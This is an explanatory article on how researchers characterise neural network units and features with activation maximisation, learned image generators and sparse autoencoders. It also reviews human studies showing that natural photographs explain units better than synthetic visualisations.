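# Characterising Neural Network Features with Natural-Looking Inputs

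## Units, features and the inputs that excite them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It has a series of layers, each computing a list of numbers from the list before it. Anyone with access to the network can read all these numbers, but they are unlabelled, so interpretability researchers try to work out what they stand for. A common method is to pick one part of the network, find inputs that make it respond strongly, and look for what those inputs have in common.

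The method comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) explains that the same procedure applies to artificial networks, where a researcher can also compute exactly how each response depends on the input.

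### Units, directions and tuning

A unit is one neuron or one channel of a network, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. In networks that process images, a channel is a set of neurons that apply the same weights at every position in the image. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge or the fact that a text is in French.

One example is unit 379 in layer 3b of InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines this unit in unusual detail. The layer ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Before that step the unit's value averages about −200, so it is active in only 11% of cases. The images with the highest activations contain curves at one particular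 angle. Images with weak activations contain imperfect curves, such as ones that are too flat or slightly rotated. Values near zero tend to come from straight lines, and the most negative values from curves more than 45 degrees away from the best angle.

A unit's tuning is the whole pattern of its responses, from the strongest to the weakest. A tuning curve shows part of this pattern by plotting the unit's activation against one property of the input. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a companion study of other units, describes the tuning curve as a standard method in neuroscience. For unit 379, the curve over angles is a single bump. Other units in the layer have bumps centred at other angles, and together they cover nearly all angles.

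The input that excites a unit most is one point on such a curve and may be unrepresentative. Unit 379 rarely responds strongly, so Cammarata and colleagues estimated how much each level of activation contributes to its average output. They used more than 800 hand-labelled images to determine what the unit responds to at each level. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the average output. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and a closer look did reveal subtle curves that the labeller had missed. Still, by that count, the description of one of the best understood units in any network covers a little over half of its output.

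A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's units, and an input's score along it is the dot product of the weights and the input's activations. In a layer with only two units, one photograph might give the activations (3, 1) and another (1, 3). Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the first photograph scores 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 and the second scores 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.0. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so along the direction (1, 0) the photographs score 3 and 1.

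Researchers have long disagreed about whether single units deserve special attention among all possible directions. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that scored highest on single units and on random directions, and found both sets equally coherent. They concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole. However, they compared the sets by looking at rows of images, and later work qualifies their finding. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do, and they cite a similar finding by Bau, Zhou and colleagues. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that a function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes the unit directions special and may encourage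 features to line up with them. This is a plausible explanation for the difference, but there is no reason to expect features to line up with units in layers without such a function.

### Two ways to find an exciting input

Dataset search runs the network over a collection of real inputs and keeps those with the highest activations. In symbols, close to those of Szegedy and colleagues, it looks for

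x′ = argmax over x in D of h(x) · v

where D is the collection, h(x) is the list of activations that the layer produces for input x, and v is the direction of interest. The results are real by construction. A researcher can also look beyond the top of the list. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, for instance, draws examples at random from ten equal bands between zero and the highest activation observed, precisely because the top examples alone can mislead.

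One drawback of the search is that it requires a pass over a large collection, although Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, note that a single pass can serve thousands of directions. The collection may also lack the inputs that would show what a unit responds to. Real inputs contain many things together, which can make it hard to tell which of them excites the unit. For example, many of the images that excite unit 379 most are photographs of clocks, and someone who saw only those might well call it a clock detector. Nguyen and colleagues add that the usual practice of inspecting the top nine images may reveal only one of the several kinds of input to which a unit responds.

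Activation maximisation builds the input instead. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced it in 2009, and its general form is

x* = argmax over x of [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here x is any possible input, a(x) is the activation to be raised, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the input looks less natural, and λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the penalty. For example, R(x) may measure how much neighbouring pixels differ. The result, x*, is a feature visualisation. a(x) can be the activation of one unit or a quantity computed from several. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the sum over a group of units, while *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the dot product of the activation vector with a direction, divided by the vector's length so that an input does not score highly just because its activation vector is long.

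For images the usual method is gradient ascent. The search begins with an image of random noise. For a network that takes images of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, that image is a list of 154,587 numbers. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The network processes the current image, which gives a(x).
2. Backpropagation, the same calculation that serves to train networks, works backwards from a(x) and gives the derivative of the activation with respect to every pixel value. The weights stay fixed.
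3. The program changes every pixel value at once:

x_new = x + ε [∂a/∂x − λ ∂R/∂x]

The step size ε is a small number that the researcher picks by trial. Suppose λ is zero, and raising the red value of one pixel by 0.01 would raise the activation by 0.002. The derivative is then 0.2, and with ε = 0.5 the step adds 0.1 to that red value. After many such steps the activation stops rising or reaches a target. The result is a local maximum, so a better image may exist elsewhere. According to Nguyen and colleagues, searches from different random images often converge on similar results, so repetition alone does not reveal everything a unit responds to. Text is harder because it consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), which cannot be changed by small amounts.

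### Why the search drifts to noise

With λ = 0, this procedure rarely produces a recognisable image. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimised for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an image classifier. The network labels it a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like fine-grained noise. Nguyen and colleagues also interpret the penalty as a belief about which images are likely, so setting λ to zero amounts to treating every image as equally likely.

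That is a poor assumption, because almost all possible images look like static. With 256 levels per value, the number of possible images of 227 by 227 pixels has more than 370,000 digits. Photographs are a tiny fraction of these, and training adjusts the network's responses only on photographs, so its responses to other images are a by-product. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits. For 98.35% of them, the network gave some digit a probability above one half, and its average confidence in these answers was 92.8%.

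Unfamiliarity only partly explains why the search goes to noise so readily when it could also climb towards something recognisable. Another reason, which is the second half of the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues, is that many small changes add up. Consider a unit that computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If every pixel changes by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the activation rises by εmn. With n = 154,587, weights all of size 0.01 and a change of 1/255 per pixel, the smallest that an ordinary image file can record, the rise is about 6. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel and typically move the activation by about 0.015. A gradient points exactly to the changes that add up. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that common deep network designs behave enough like weighted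 sums for the same reasoning to apply.

The same sensitivity produces adversarial examples, inputs that look almost identical to ordinary ones but that the network misclassifies. Szegedy and colleagues, who first described them, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. They made AlexNet, an early image classifier, label a varied set of photographs as ostriches with an average distortion of 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in an image file. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images barely readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

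The two papers disagree about where such inputs lie. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that they occur in rare pockets, scattered so densely that one lies near almost every image. Goodfellow and colleagues moved away from an image in a single direction and found wrong answers over long unbroken stretches, which is evidence against pockets. If Goodfellow and colleagues are right, an unconstrained search can easily end in noise, because such inputs fill a large part of the surrounding space.

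The network's design also contributes to the noise. Many image networks skip positions or pool neighbouring values between layers, and Olah and colleagues show that these operations create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They acknowledge that the cause of the noise is not fully understood. One result suggests that the network's sensitivity to small changes is a large part of the cause. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) applied the plain search, without any penalty, to networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes. The search produced recognisable features that stayed the same from one starting image to another.

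### What a natural-looking input is for

Researchers want natural-looking inputs for two reasons. First, people can interpret them, whereas nobody can identify a feature from an image that looks like static. Second, they resemble the inputs a network receives in ordinary use. If a network classifies photographs, a response that only noise can trigger may play no part in its normal work. An input can serve one purpose without the other. For example, a clean line drawing of a curve is easy to interpret but is not a typical photograph.

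The input that most strongly activates a unit is not always the clearest example of what the unit responds to. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied activation maximisation to a network that predicts the responses of brain regions. For a region known to respond to faces, every run produced a face-like image, but the clearest face did not have the highest predicted response. The paper also warns that the optimised images go beyond anything in the natural distribution, so conclusions about the brain region may depend on quirks of the model.

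Olah and colleagues arrange the methods on a spectrum from no penalty to dataset search, which amounts to the strictest penalty. Towards the strict end, the images become more realistic, but it becomes harder to tell what came from the network and what came from the penalty. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly objects that hand-made penalties may introduce biases of their own.

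An unnatural input can also reveal a trigger too rare to appear in any available collection, or show how a network behaves outside its data. Simple drawings of curves drive unit 379 up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and barely visible changes in their angle or curvature can change its response by several standard deviations. Nguyen and colleagues describe a network for recognising activities in video, for which the optimised videos came out as unrelated frames in no sensible order. This led them to shuffle the frames of real videos, and the network gave similar answers, so it was evidently ignoring the order of events. In another test they trained a classifier on images with swapped colour channels, and the feature visualisations showed the wrong colours. A penalty strong enough to force ordinary colours would have hidden the fault.

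### Units with several features, and sparse autoencoders

All of this assumes that a unit responds to only one feature. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines a polysemantic unit as one that responds to many unrelated features. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies.

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the directions of some features must overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks do this when each feature is rarely present, and that the overlap causes interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in others.

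Superposition would explain many polysemantic units, but superposition and polysemanticity are distinct. Shi, Li and colleagues note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that a layer can keep all its feature directions at right angles to one another and still have polysemantic units if those directions don't line up with the units.

If features lie along directions that match no unit, someone has to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations h as a longer list z and then to recover h from it:

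encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

decoder: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are lists of learned constants, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Some SAEs use another function in place of ReLU. Training brings ĥ close to h while a penalty keeps most entries of z at zero for any one input. Each entry of z is a latent, and researchers hope each latent corresponds to one feature.

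Maximising latent i means replacing a(x) with z_i in the general objective, where z_i = ReLU(w_i · h + b_i) and w_i is the i-th row of W_enc. The search therefore looks for an input whose activations have the largest possible dot product with w_i. This is activation maximisation for a direction, except that the latent is zero below a threshold. The resulting input shows what switches the latent on, but not what the rest of the network does with that information. Shi and colleagues stress that a network need not use a feature that people can describe well.

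Gorton applied SAEs to the layers of InceptionV1 that contain the curve detectors. Some latents responded to curves at angles that no single unit covered. A unit that responded to curves in two very different orientations split mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the combined latent weakened and the other two grew, which suggests that the combined latent was a flaw of the SAE. She presents these as early examples, not a systematic test. Latents in general are best regarded as estimates of features. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

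Describing a network by the inputs that excite it raises two questions. The first is whether requiring those inputs to look natural makes the description of a feature more accurate or only easier to read. The second is whether a single unit is the right thing to describe, since the network may spread one feature over many units and put several features into one unit.

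## Image priors: from hand-made penalties to a learned generator

Between 2013 and 2016, researchers tried to stop activation maximisation from producing noise by using simple rules about photographs, such as that neighbouring pixels are usually similar and extreme colours are rare. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced most of these rules with a generator, a neural network that had learned to produce realistic images. They searched over the generator's inputs instead of pixels. Newer methods have since taken over, but with any learned prior, a realistic image may reflect the prior more than the unit.

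### Hand-made penalties

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) compared the main hand-made penalties on output units of CaffeNet. One of these, the α-norm, which Simonyan and colleagues introduced in 2013, raises the size of each pixel's difference from the average image to a power α and adds up the results. With α = 6, a pixel twice as far from the average adds 64 times as much to the penalty. This discourages extreme pixel values, but the overall mix of colours stays unrealistic.

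Blur acts on fine-grained noise. Yosinski and colleagues (2015) blurred the image slightly at every step, so that the update became

x_new = r(x) + ε ∂a/∂x

where r(x) is the blurred image. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradients of light to patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel, and blurring weakens the finest waves most. Sharp edges also depend on fine waves, so they fade along with the noise.

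Total variation, which Mahendran and Vedaldi applied in 2015, penalises sharp edges less. In its simplest form, it is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of ten pixels, a clean edge from 0 to 1 has a penalty of 1, the same as a smooth slope from 0 to 1, so total variation does not favour softening the edge. A row that alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 has a penalty of 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, despite its much lower contrast.

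Jitter, from Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), optimises a randomly placed window of a larger canvas at each step. For CaffeNet, which takes images of 227 by 227 pixels, the canvas can be, for example, 272 by 272. This discourages patterns that excite the unit only in one exact position. The images are crisp but have odd colours and repeated fragments. Wei and colleagues (2015) used a patch prior, which compares small patches of the image with the most similar patches in a database of real images and penalises the distance between them. It improves the colours, though an image for the "beacon" class still contained several pieces of lighthouse.

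Nguyen and colleagues judged by eye that total variation alone worked as well as total variation with jitter, and better than earlier methods. Blur worked equally well if they added jitter and gradually reduced the blur during the search.

These penalties act on small neighbourhoods, so they cannot distinguish one whole pepper from five scattered pieces of pepper. The gradient strengthens the pepper already in the image and also starts new ones elsewhere, and the penalties don't separate these two effects. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the repetition by first producing a blurry central object and then sharpening mainly the pixels around the centre, but this didn't guarantee a single object.

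The most widely used hand-made method came slightly later, when Olah and colleagues extended jitter to a set of random transformations in *Feature Visualization* (2017). At each step, their program pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding. An image scores well only if it excites the unit under most of these transformations. The search runs for 2,560 steps with Adam, a common variant of gradient ascent, at a learning rate of 0.05.

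Olah and colleagues also made the search adjust the strengths of the waves that make up the image, rather than its pixel values. They scaled the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy, and used colour axes that are uncorrelated in the training photographs. Each step then changes broad shapes more and fine patterns less. This cannot move the maxima of the objective, but it can affect which maximum the search reaches. They could not tell whether the change acts as a prior or only speeds up the search, although it seemed to reduce the noise when every other penalty was switched off. Later tests with human participants used images from this method.

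### Training the generator

The generator that Nguyen and colleagues used came from Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*. They trained it to run an image classifier in reverse, from the activations of one layer back to the photograph. For the version that reverses CaffeNet, the training involves four networks:

- The encoder E consists of CaffeNet's layers up to fc6, the first of its three fully connected layers. It turns a photograph x into a code h = E(x), a list of 4,096 numbers.
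- The generator G turns the code back into an image, G(h).
- The comparator C consists of CaffeNet's convolutional layers, and it turns an image into a list of features.
- The discriminator D outputs the probability that an image is a real photograph.

E and C stay fixed. Training adjusts G to reduce the loss

L = λ_img ‖G(h) − x‖² + λ_feat ‖C(G(h)) − C(x)‖² − λ_adv log D(G(h))

summed over the training photographs, where the λs are weights. The first term compares the generated image with the original pixel by pixel, and the second compares their features. The third is the adversarial loss, which falls as D gives the generated image a higher probability of being real. Meanwhile, training adjusts D to give high probabilities to photographs and low ones to generated images, so the standard that G has to meet keeps rising.

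Dosovitskiy and Brox removed the terms one at a time. The pixel term alone gave blurry images, because a code does not record the exact position of every detail and the safest guess under a pixel-by-pixel comparison is an average of the possible positions. For example, if the image is a pattern of black and white stripes, plain grey has half the error of the same stripes shifted by one stripe width. Without the adversarial term, the images were noisy, because many unnatural images have the same features as a given photograph. Without the feature term, they were sharp but showed the wrong objects. The pixel term mattered least and mainly made training more stable.

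Their measurements show the same trade-off. As a percentage of the average distance between two different test images, the error with the pixel term alone was 46% in pixels and 79% in features. With the full loss, the pixel error rose to 55% and the feature error fell to 48%.

### Searching the code space

To visualise a unit, Nguyen and colleagues looked for the code

h* = argmax over h of [a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖]

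with λ = 0.005. The network that contains the unit is the target network, and it need not be CaffeNet. Each step of the search goes as follows:

1. G turns the current code h into an image x = G(h).
2. The target network processes the image, which gives the activation a(x).
3. Backpropagation gives the derivatives for the pixels, as in a pixel search, and then continues through G to the code. For the j-th number in the code, the result is

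∂a/∂h_j = Σ_i (∂a/∂x_i)(∂x_i/∂h_j)

4. The program moves all 4,096 numbers a small step along these derivatives, minus the derivative of the penalty. It then clips each number to lie between 0 and three standard deviations, as measured on real photographs.

Clipping acts as a second, rough prior, this time on the code, and it improved the images substantially.

The noise largely disappears because of the sum in step 3. A search in pixel space can change all 154,587 values independently, whereas changing one code number alters many pixels together, and from any given code the image can move in at most 4,096 independent directions. A noise pattern that would excite the unit still appears in ∂a/∂x, but it hardly affects the code unless G can produce something similar.

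Using a learned generator does not guarantee recognisable images. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) applied an improved version of the method to a network that writes captions, and some of the resulting images scored highly for the requested caption but were unrecognisable.

The choice of layer for the code also matters. Nguyen and colleagues compared generators for two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Codes from the fully connected layer fc6 gave the best images, while codes from the convolutional layers gave repeated fragments. They think this happens because each number in a convolutional code describes only a small part of the image, so the search has to set every part without information about the overall arrangement.

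### What the images showed

Many of the images for CaffeNet's output units, which correspond to the 1,000 ImageNet classes, showed one whole object in plausible surroundings. The table lamp was complete and centred, and the lawn mower stood on grass. These images were evidence against an earlier hypothesis that classifiers learn only local details such as colours and textures.

Nguyen and colleagues judged image quality by eye. They argued that no rigorous measure of interpretability to humans existed, and left readers to compare the images for themselves. To limit flattering choices, they compared their method with older ones on categories that earlier papers had already published, and included 120 randomly picked visualisations in the supplement. However, they chose the penalty weight, learning rate and number of steps by trying random settings and keeping those that gave the best-looking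 images. Activation could not serve as a check on that choice, because they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its unit and how recognisable it was.

They then visualised hidden units in all eight layers of CaffeNet and compared the results with images produced with hand-made penalties. The two methods often agreed on what a unit responds to. The generator's colours and textures were more realistic, but it drew the faces of people and animals poorly.

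A more independent comparison used a network with AlexNet's design but trained to classify 205 kinds of scene. Zhou and colleagues had already found the image regions that excite its hidden units, and people had labelled what those regions had in common. The generated images fitted the labels. For one unit whose label was about television screens, the images also showed people on television, which the label did not include.

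### Does the image reflect the unit or the generator?

A generator trained to produce realistic images might turn almost any target into a pleasant picture. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. For the first network, they swapped the colour channels in the altered copies, as already described. For the second, they cut each photograph into quarters and rearranged them at random, and for the third they blurred the photographs. They used the same generator for all three networks, trained only on ordinary photographs. It often produced coherent, sharp objects for the ordinary classes, but it produced cut-up objects for the quartered classes and washed-out ones for the blurred classes.

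Nguyen and colleagues also studied classes whose generated images looked odd, such as a school bus at the edge of the frame. Only 2% of the training photographs of school buses showed the whole bus in a standard view, compared with 31% for table lamps. They moved the standard views of five such classes into new classes and trained a network on all 1,005 classes. The generator produced whole buses with wheels and windows for the new school bus unit, but still produced odd views for the unit trained on the remaining photographs. This is good evidence for the method, because the generator could evidently draw whole buses but did so only for the unit trained to recognise them.

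They also checked whether the generator had memorised training photographs. For a sample of generated images, they found the nearest training photograph of the same class in pixel space and in the feature space of each of CaffeNet's eight layers, and saw no sign of copying.

A test on poorly trained networks is harder to interpret. A network trained on only 10% of ImageNet classified 20.2% of new photographs correctly, against 57.4% for the fully trained one. Its visualisations were worse, which shows that the target network affects their quality. But they were still recognisable despite the network's low accuracy, so some of that clarity may have come from the generator.

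The method also worked on other data. A generator trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of pictures of objects, produced realistic ballrooms and jail cells for the output units of the scene network, although it had never trained on those categories. With GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet, the images got worse the more the classifier's design differed from CaffeNet's. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that either this mismatch or the greater depth of these networks could be responsible.

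This weakens the case somewhat, because the tests with altered photographs all used targets of CaffeNet's own design. The generator's code is a CaffeNet layer, and it was trained using CaffeNet's features to measure similarity, so it suits that design unusually well. The tests also concern output units, for which the right answer is known from the training labels. Hidden units have no such answer, and the poor faces show how the generator's limits could mislead someone about a unit. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 survey that a powerful prior brings a higher risk of misleading images.

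The best safeguard is to test what a visualisation suggests on real inputs. In one case from the survey, images generated to make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch" showed branches but no birds. The researchers then edited the bird out of a photograph of a bird on a branch. The network's caption still mentioned a bird, so the network must have relied heavily on the branch.

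### Several kinds of image for one unit

Generated images of the same class tended to look alike. For the cardoon, a thistle-like plant, the search kept returning a close-up against a green background, regardless of its starting point. These images closely resembled the nine photographs that activate the unit most, which suggests that they accurately show what it responds to most strongly. But random photographs of cardoons vary much more.

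*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* had addressed this problem a few months earlier, with hand-made penalties. Nguyen and colleagues used the word facets for the different kinds of image that excite one unit. To find the facets of an output unit, they took the roughly 1,300 training photographs of its class and proceeded as follows:

1. Record the 4,096 activations of CaffeNet's layer fc7 for each photograph.
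2. Reduce each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, and then to a point on a plane with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together.
3. Divide the points into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of ten centres.
4. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
5. Start activation maximisation from this blurry average instead of from noise.

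Images for the "bell pepper" unit showed a single red pepper, a group of yellow ones and green ones on the plant. Those for the "grocery store" unit showed rows of produce, a cashier and a storefront seen from the car park. The images were also more realistic than earlier ones because the average supplied a rough layout and colour scheme.

The search does more than return what the researchers put in. Starting from a blend of two photographs of ostriches, it usually settled on one type of scene and redrew the birds. Some clusters for the "ostrich" unit contained mostly other animals, but the search moved to ostriches even when it started from their averages. The reason it leaves its starting point can be unclear, though. Starting from an average of stuffed peppers, it did not produce a proper stuffed pepper, perhaps because the unit responds little to stuffing or because whole peppers are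 easier to reach. Researchers also choose the number of facets, since they set how many clusters k-means returns.

For hidden units, the researchers started from the 1,000 of 50,000 validation images that activated each unit most. The first two layers showed no noticeable facets, and from the third layer on the facets became more diverse. But in fc6 and fc7, the search often reached the same image from very different starting points. For one fc6 unit, it always produced something like a turtle wearing goggles. The photographs that activated this unit included turtles, scuba divers and sharks, but also bells, human faces and trucks. The unit may be polysemantic, it may contribute to a code spread over many units, or it may respond to a round outline. The researchers tried two methods for locating the responsible pixels, but neither showed which explanation was correct.

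Olah and colleagues got variety more simply, and without photographs, by optimising several images at once and adding a term that penalises similarity between them. In InceptionV1, one unit's ordinary visualisation resembled the top of a dog's head. The varied set suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur, and real images supported this, including one of a spoon similar to fur in colour and texture. Penalising similarity can also add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes.

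### What replaced the 2016 generator

*Plug & Play Generative Networks* improved the generator method within the year by replacing the crude penalty on the code with a learned one. Nguyen and colleagues used the update

h_new = h + ε₁[E(G(h)) − h] + ε₂ ∂ log p/∂h + noise

where p is the probability that the target network gives to the chosen class. The first bracket is the difference between the code and the result of drawing it and encoding the drawing again. A code typical of real photographs should change little on this round trip, so the term pulls the search towards such codes. The images became much more varied. For a hidden AlexNet unit known as a face detector, they included human faces, dog faces and objects that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house.

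Research on artificial networks then moved in two directions, one of which avoids a learned image model. Olah and colleagues took this approach in 2017, as did *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method called MACO. MACO fixes the strengths of the waves that make up an image at natural values and adjusts only their positions. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents MACO as the first method to give usable visualisations for large modern networks without a learned prior. In the 2023 tests, however, people still found a vision transformer harder to interpret than two convolutional networks.

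The other direction keeps the learned prior and replaces the generator with a diffusion model, a newer kind that gradually turns noise into an image. *DEXTER* (2025), for example, adjusts a text prompt until the images that Stable Diffusion makes from it excite the chosen units. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that restricting the search to prompts loses information, especially for hidden units. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) studies diffusion models themselves, using gradient ascent to visualise features inside them. In neuroscience, two teams used the 2016 generators to find images that excite neurons in living macaques.

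## Photographs against synthetic images: tests with human participants

The researchers who developed these visualisation methods mostly judged the images by eye. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim described a stricter test, now known as forward prediction or forward simulation. A person sees an explanation of a model and a new input, and has to predict what the model will do with that input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of the explanation as the resulting gain in accuracy:

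utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

An image that looks convincing but teaches people nothing about the unit scores zero, and one that misleads them scores below zero.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) were the first to apply this test to units in the middle of a network, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (CNN stands for convolutional neural network, the family that includes InceptionV1). They wanted to know how much the synthetic images of Olah and colleagues help people and included photographs only as a simple baseline, but to their surprise, the photographs helped more.

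### One trial

Each trial concerns one unit of InceptionV1, a feature map (channel) whose activation is averaged over all positions in the image. In the standard version, one side of the screen shows nine reference images that excite the unit strongly, and the other shows nine that push its activation as low as possible. Between them are two new photographs, called queries. One excites the unit strongly, and the other produces one of its lowest activations. The participant picks the strongly activating query by clicking a number from 1 to 3, which also records their confidence. There is no time limit, and the correct answer appears afterwards. Guessing would give 50% correct.

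The reference images are either all synthetic or all photographs, but the queries are always photographs. Borowski and colleagues ranked ImageNet's 50,000 validation images by activation and took both the queries and the reference photographs from the two ends. The strongly activating query came from roughly the hundredth place, within the top 0.25% of images. They chose such extreme queries to measure the best performance people could reach, so their percentages are an upper bound.

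Experiment I tested ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, on 45 feature maps from nine successive blocks of the network. The researchers picked 36 of the maps at random and the other nine because their visualisations looked easy to interpret. Every participant judged all 45 maps with synthetic references, with photographs and with no references, and saw different queries each time.

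Experiment II tested ten experts and 13 lay people on 80 randomly chosen maps. It dropped the condition without reference images and varied the display instead. Participants saw either one or nine strongly activating images, with or without the same number of weakly activating ones.

### Photographs helped more

In Experiment I, participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthetic references and 92 ± 2% with photographs (margins are two standard errors). Without references, they were close to chance. Synthetic images therefore raised accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points and photographs by roughly 40, and people made less than half as many mistakes with photographs as with synthetic images. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were very confident much more often.

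Participants were more accurate with photographs than with synthetic images in all four displays of Experiment II. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 73 ± 4% for photographs and 65 ± 5% for synthetic images (64% in the body of the paper). With nine images of each kind, the same display as in Experiment I, accuracy was 91 ± 3% for photographs and 72 ± 4% for synthetic images. From Experiment I to Experiment II, accuracy on this display hardly changed for photographs but fell by ten points for synthetic images, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

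Experts did no better than lay people (p = 0.44), although some of the experts had worked with feature visualisations. The groups were small, so the test could have missed a modest difference. Both groups did better with photographs than with synthetic images.

Borowski and colleagues also checked whether published visualisations are unusually easy to understand. Participants were slightly more accurate on hand-picked maps than on randomly chosen ones. The difference was significant when both types of reference image were analysed together (p = 0.035), but not for synthetic images (p = 0.18) or photographs (p = 0.59) alone. Hand-picking may therefore make the method look slightly better than it is. Even on the hand-picked maps, photographs helped more than synthetic images.

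Results for some maps differed from the average. For one map, four of the ten participants were right with synthetic references and nine were right with photographs. For another, the numbers were reversed. A researcher studying a single unit therefore has reason to look at both kinds of image.

### What could explain the lead

One objection is that when the queries are photographs, reference photographs have an advantage over synthetic images, because participants can match one photograph to another by general resemblance without knowing what excites the unit. For example, unit 379 detects curves, and its top photographs often show clocks. A participant could correctly pick the query with a clock in it without noticing the curves.

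Borowski and colleagues reply to the charge of unfairness that people mainly need explanations of how networks treat natural inputs. They add that supporters of synthetic images had claimed that these images should show more exactly what a unit responds to because they need not look natural. This is a good answer. Photographs are the better guide for predicting which other photographs excite a unit, but the result leaves open whether participants had identified the feature or only recognised similar pictures.

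Later work suggests that similarity goes a long way. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, presented in 2024, replaced the participant with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating references, q⁺ and q⁻ the two queries, and s(q, E) the average similarity between a query and a set of references. The method computes how much more each query resembles the strong references than the weak ones, and turns the difference into a probability of answering correctly:

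Δ⁺ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

p = σ(α(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α is a constant that the researchers fitted to a small sample of human results. Suppose q⁺ resembles the strong references by 0.6 and the weak ones by 0.4, so Δ⁺ is 0.2. If q⁻ resembles the strong references by 0.3 and the weak ones by 0.5, then Δ⁻ is −0.2. Δ⁺ minus Δ⁻ is positive, so p is above one half and the program favours the correct query.

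The score for a unit is the average of p over 20 trials. With photographs as references, these scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on the same units, and noise in the human data would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. The researchers then used the program to select very easy and very hard units in two networks, and 236 new participants found them easy and hard as predicted. The program's only information about a unit is which images excite it. The task evidently requires little more than a good sense of visual similarity, though people may reason differently from the program.

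Participants can also use the weakly activating references as a shortcut. Some told Borowski and colleagues that when one query clearly belonged with the weak references, they chose the other by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They kept the weak references but replaced the strong ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for one network and 53.6% for another. Accuracy in this task therefore overstates how well people understand what excites a unit. Elimination can't fully explain why photographs did better than synthetic images, though, because they also did better in the displays without weak references.

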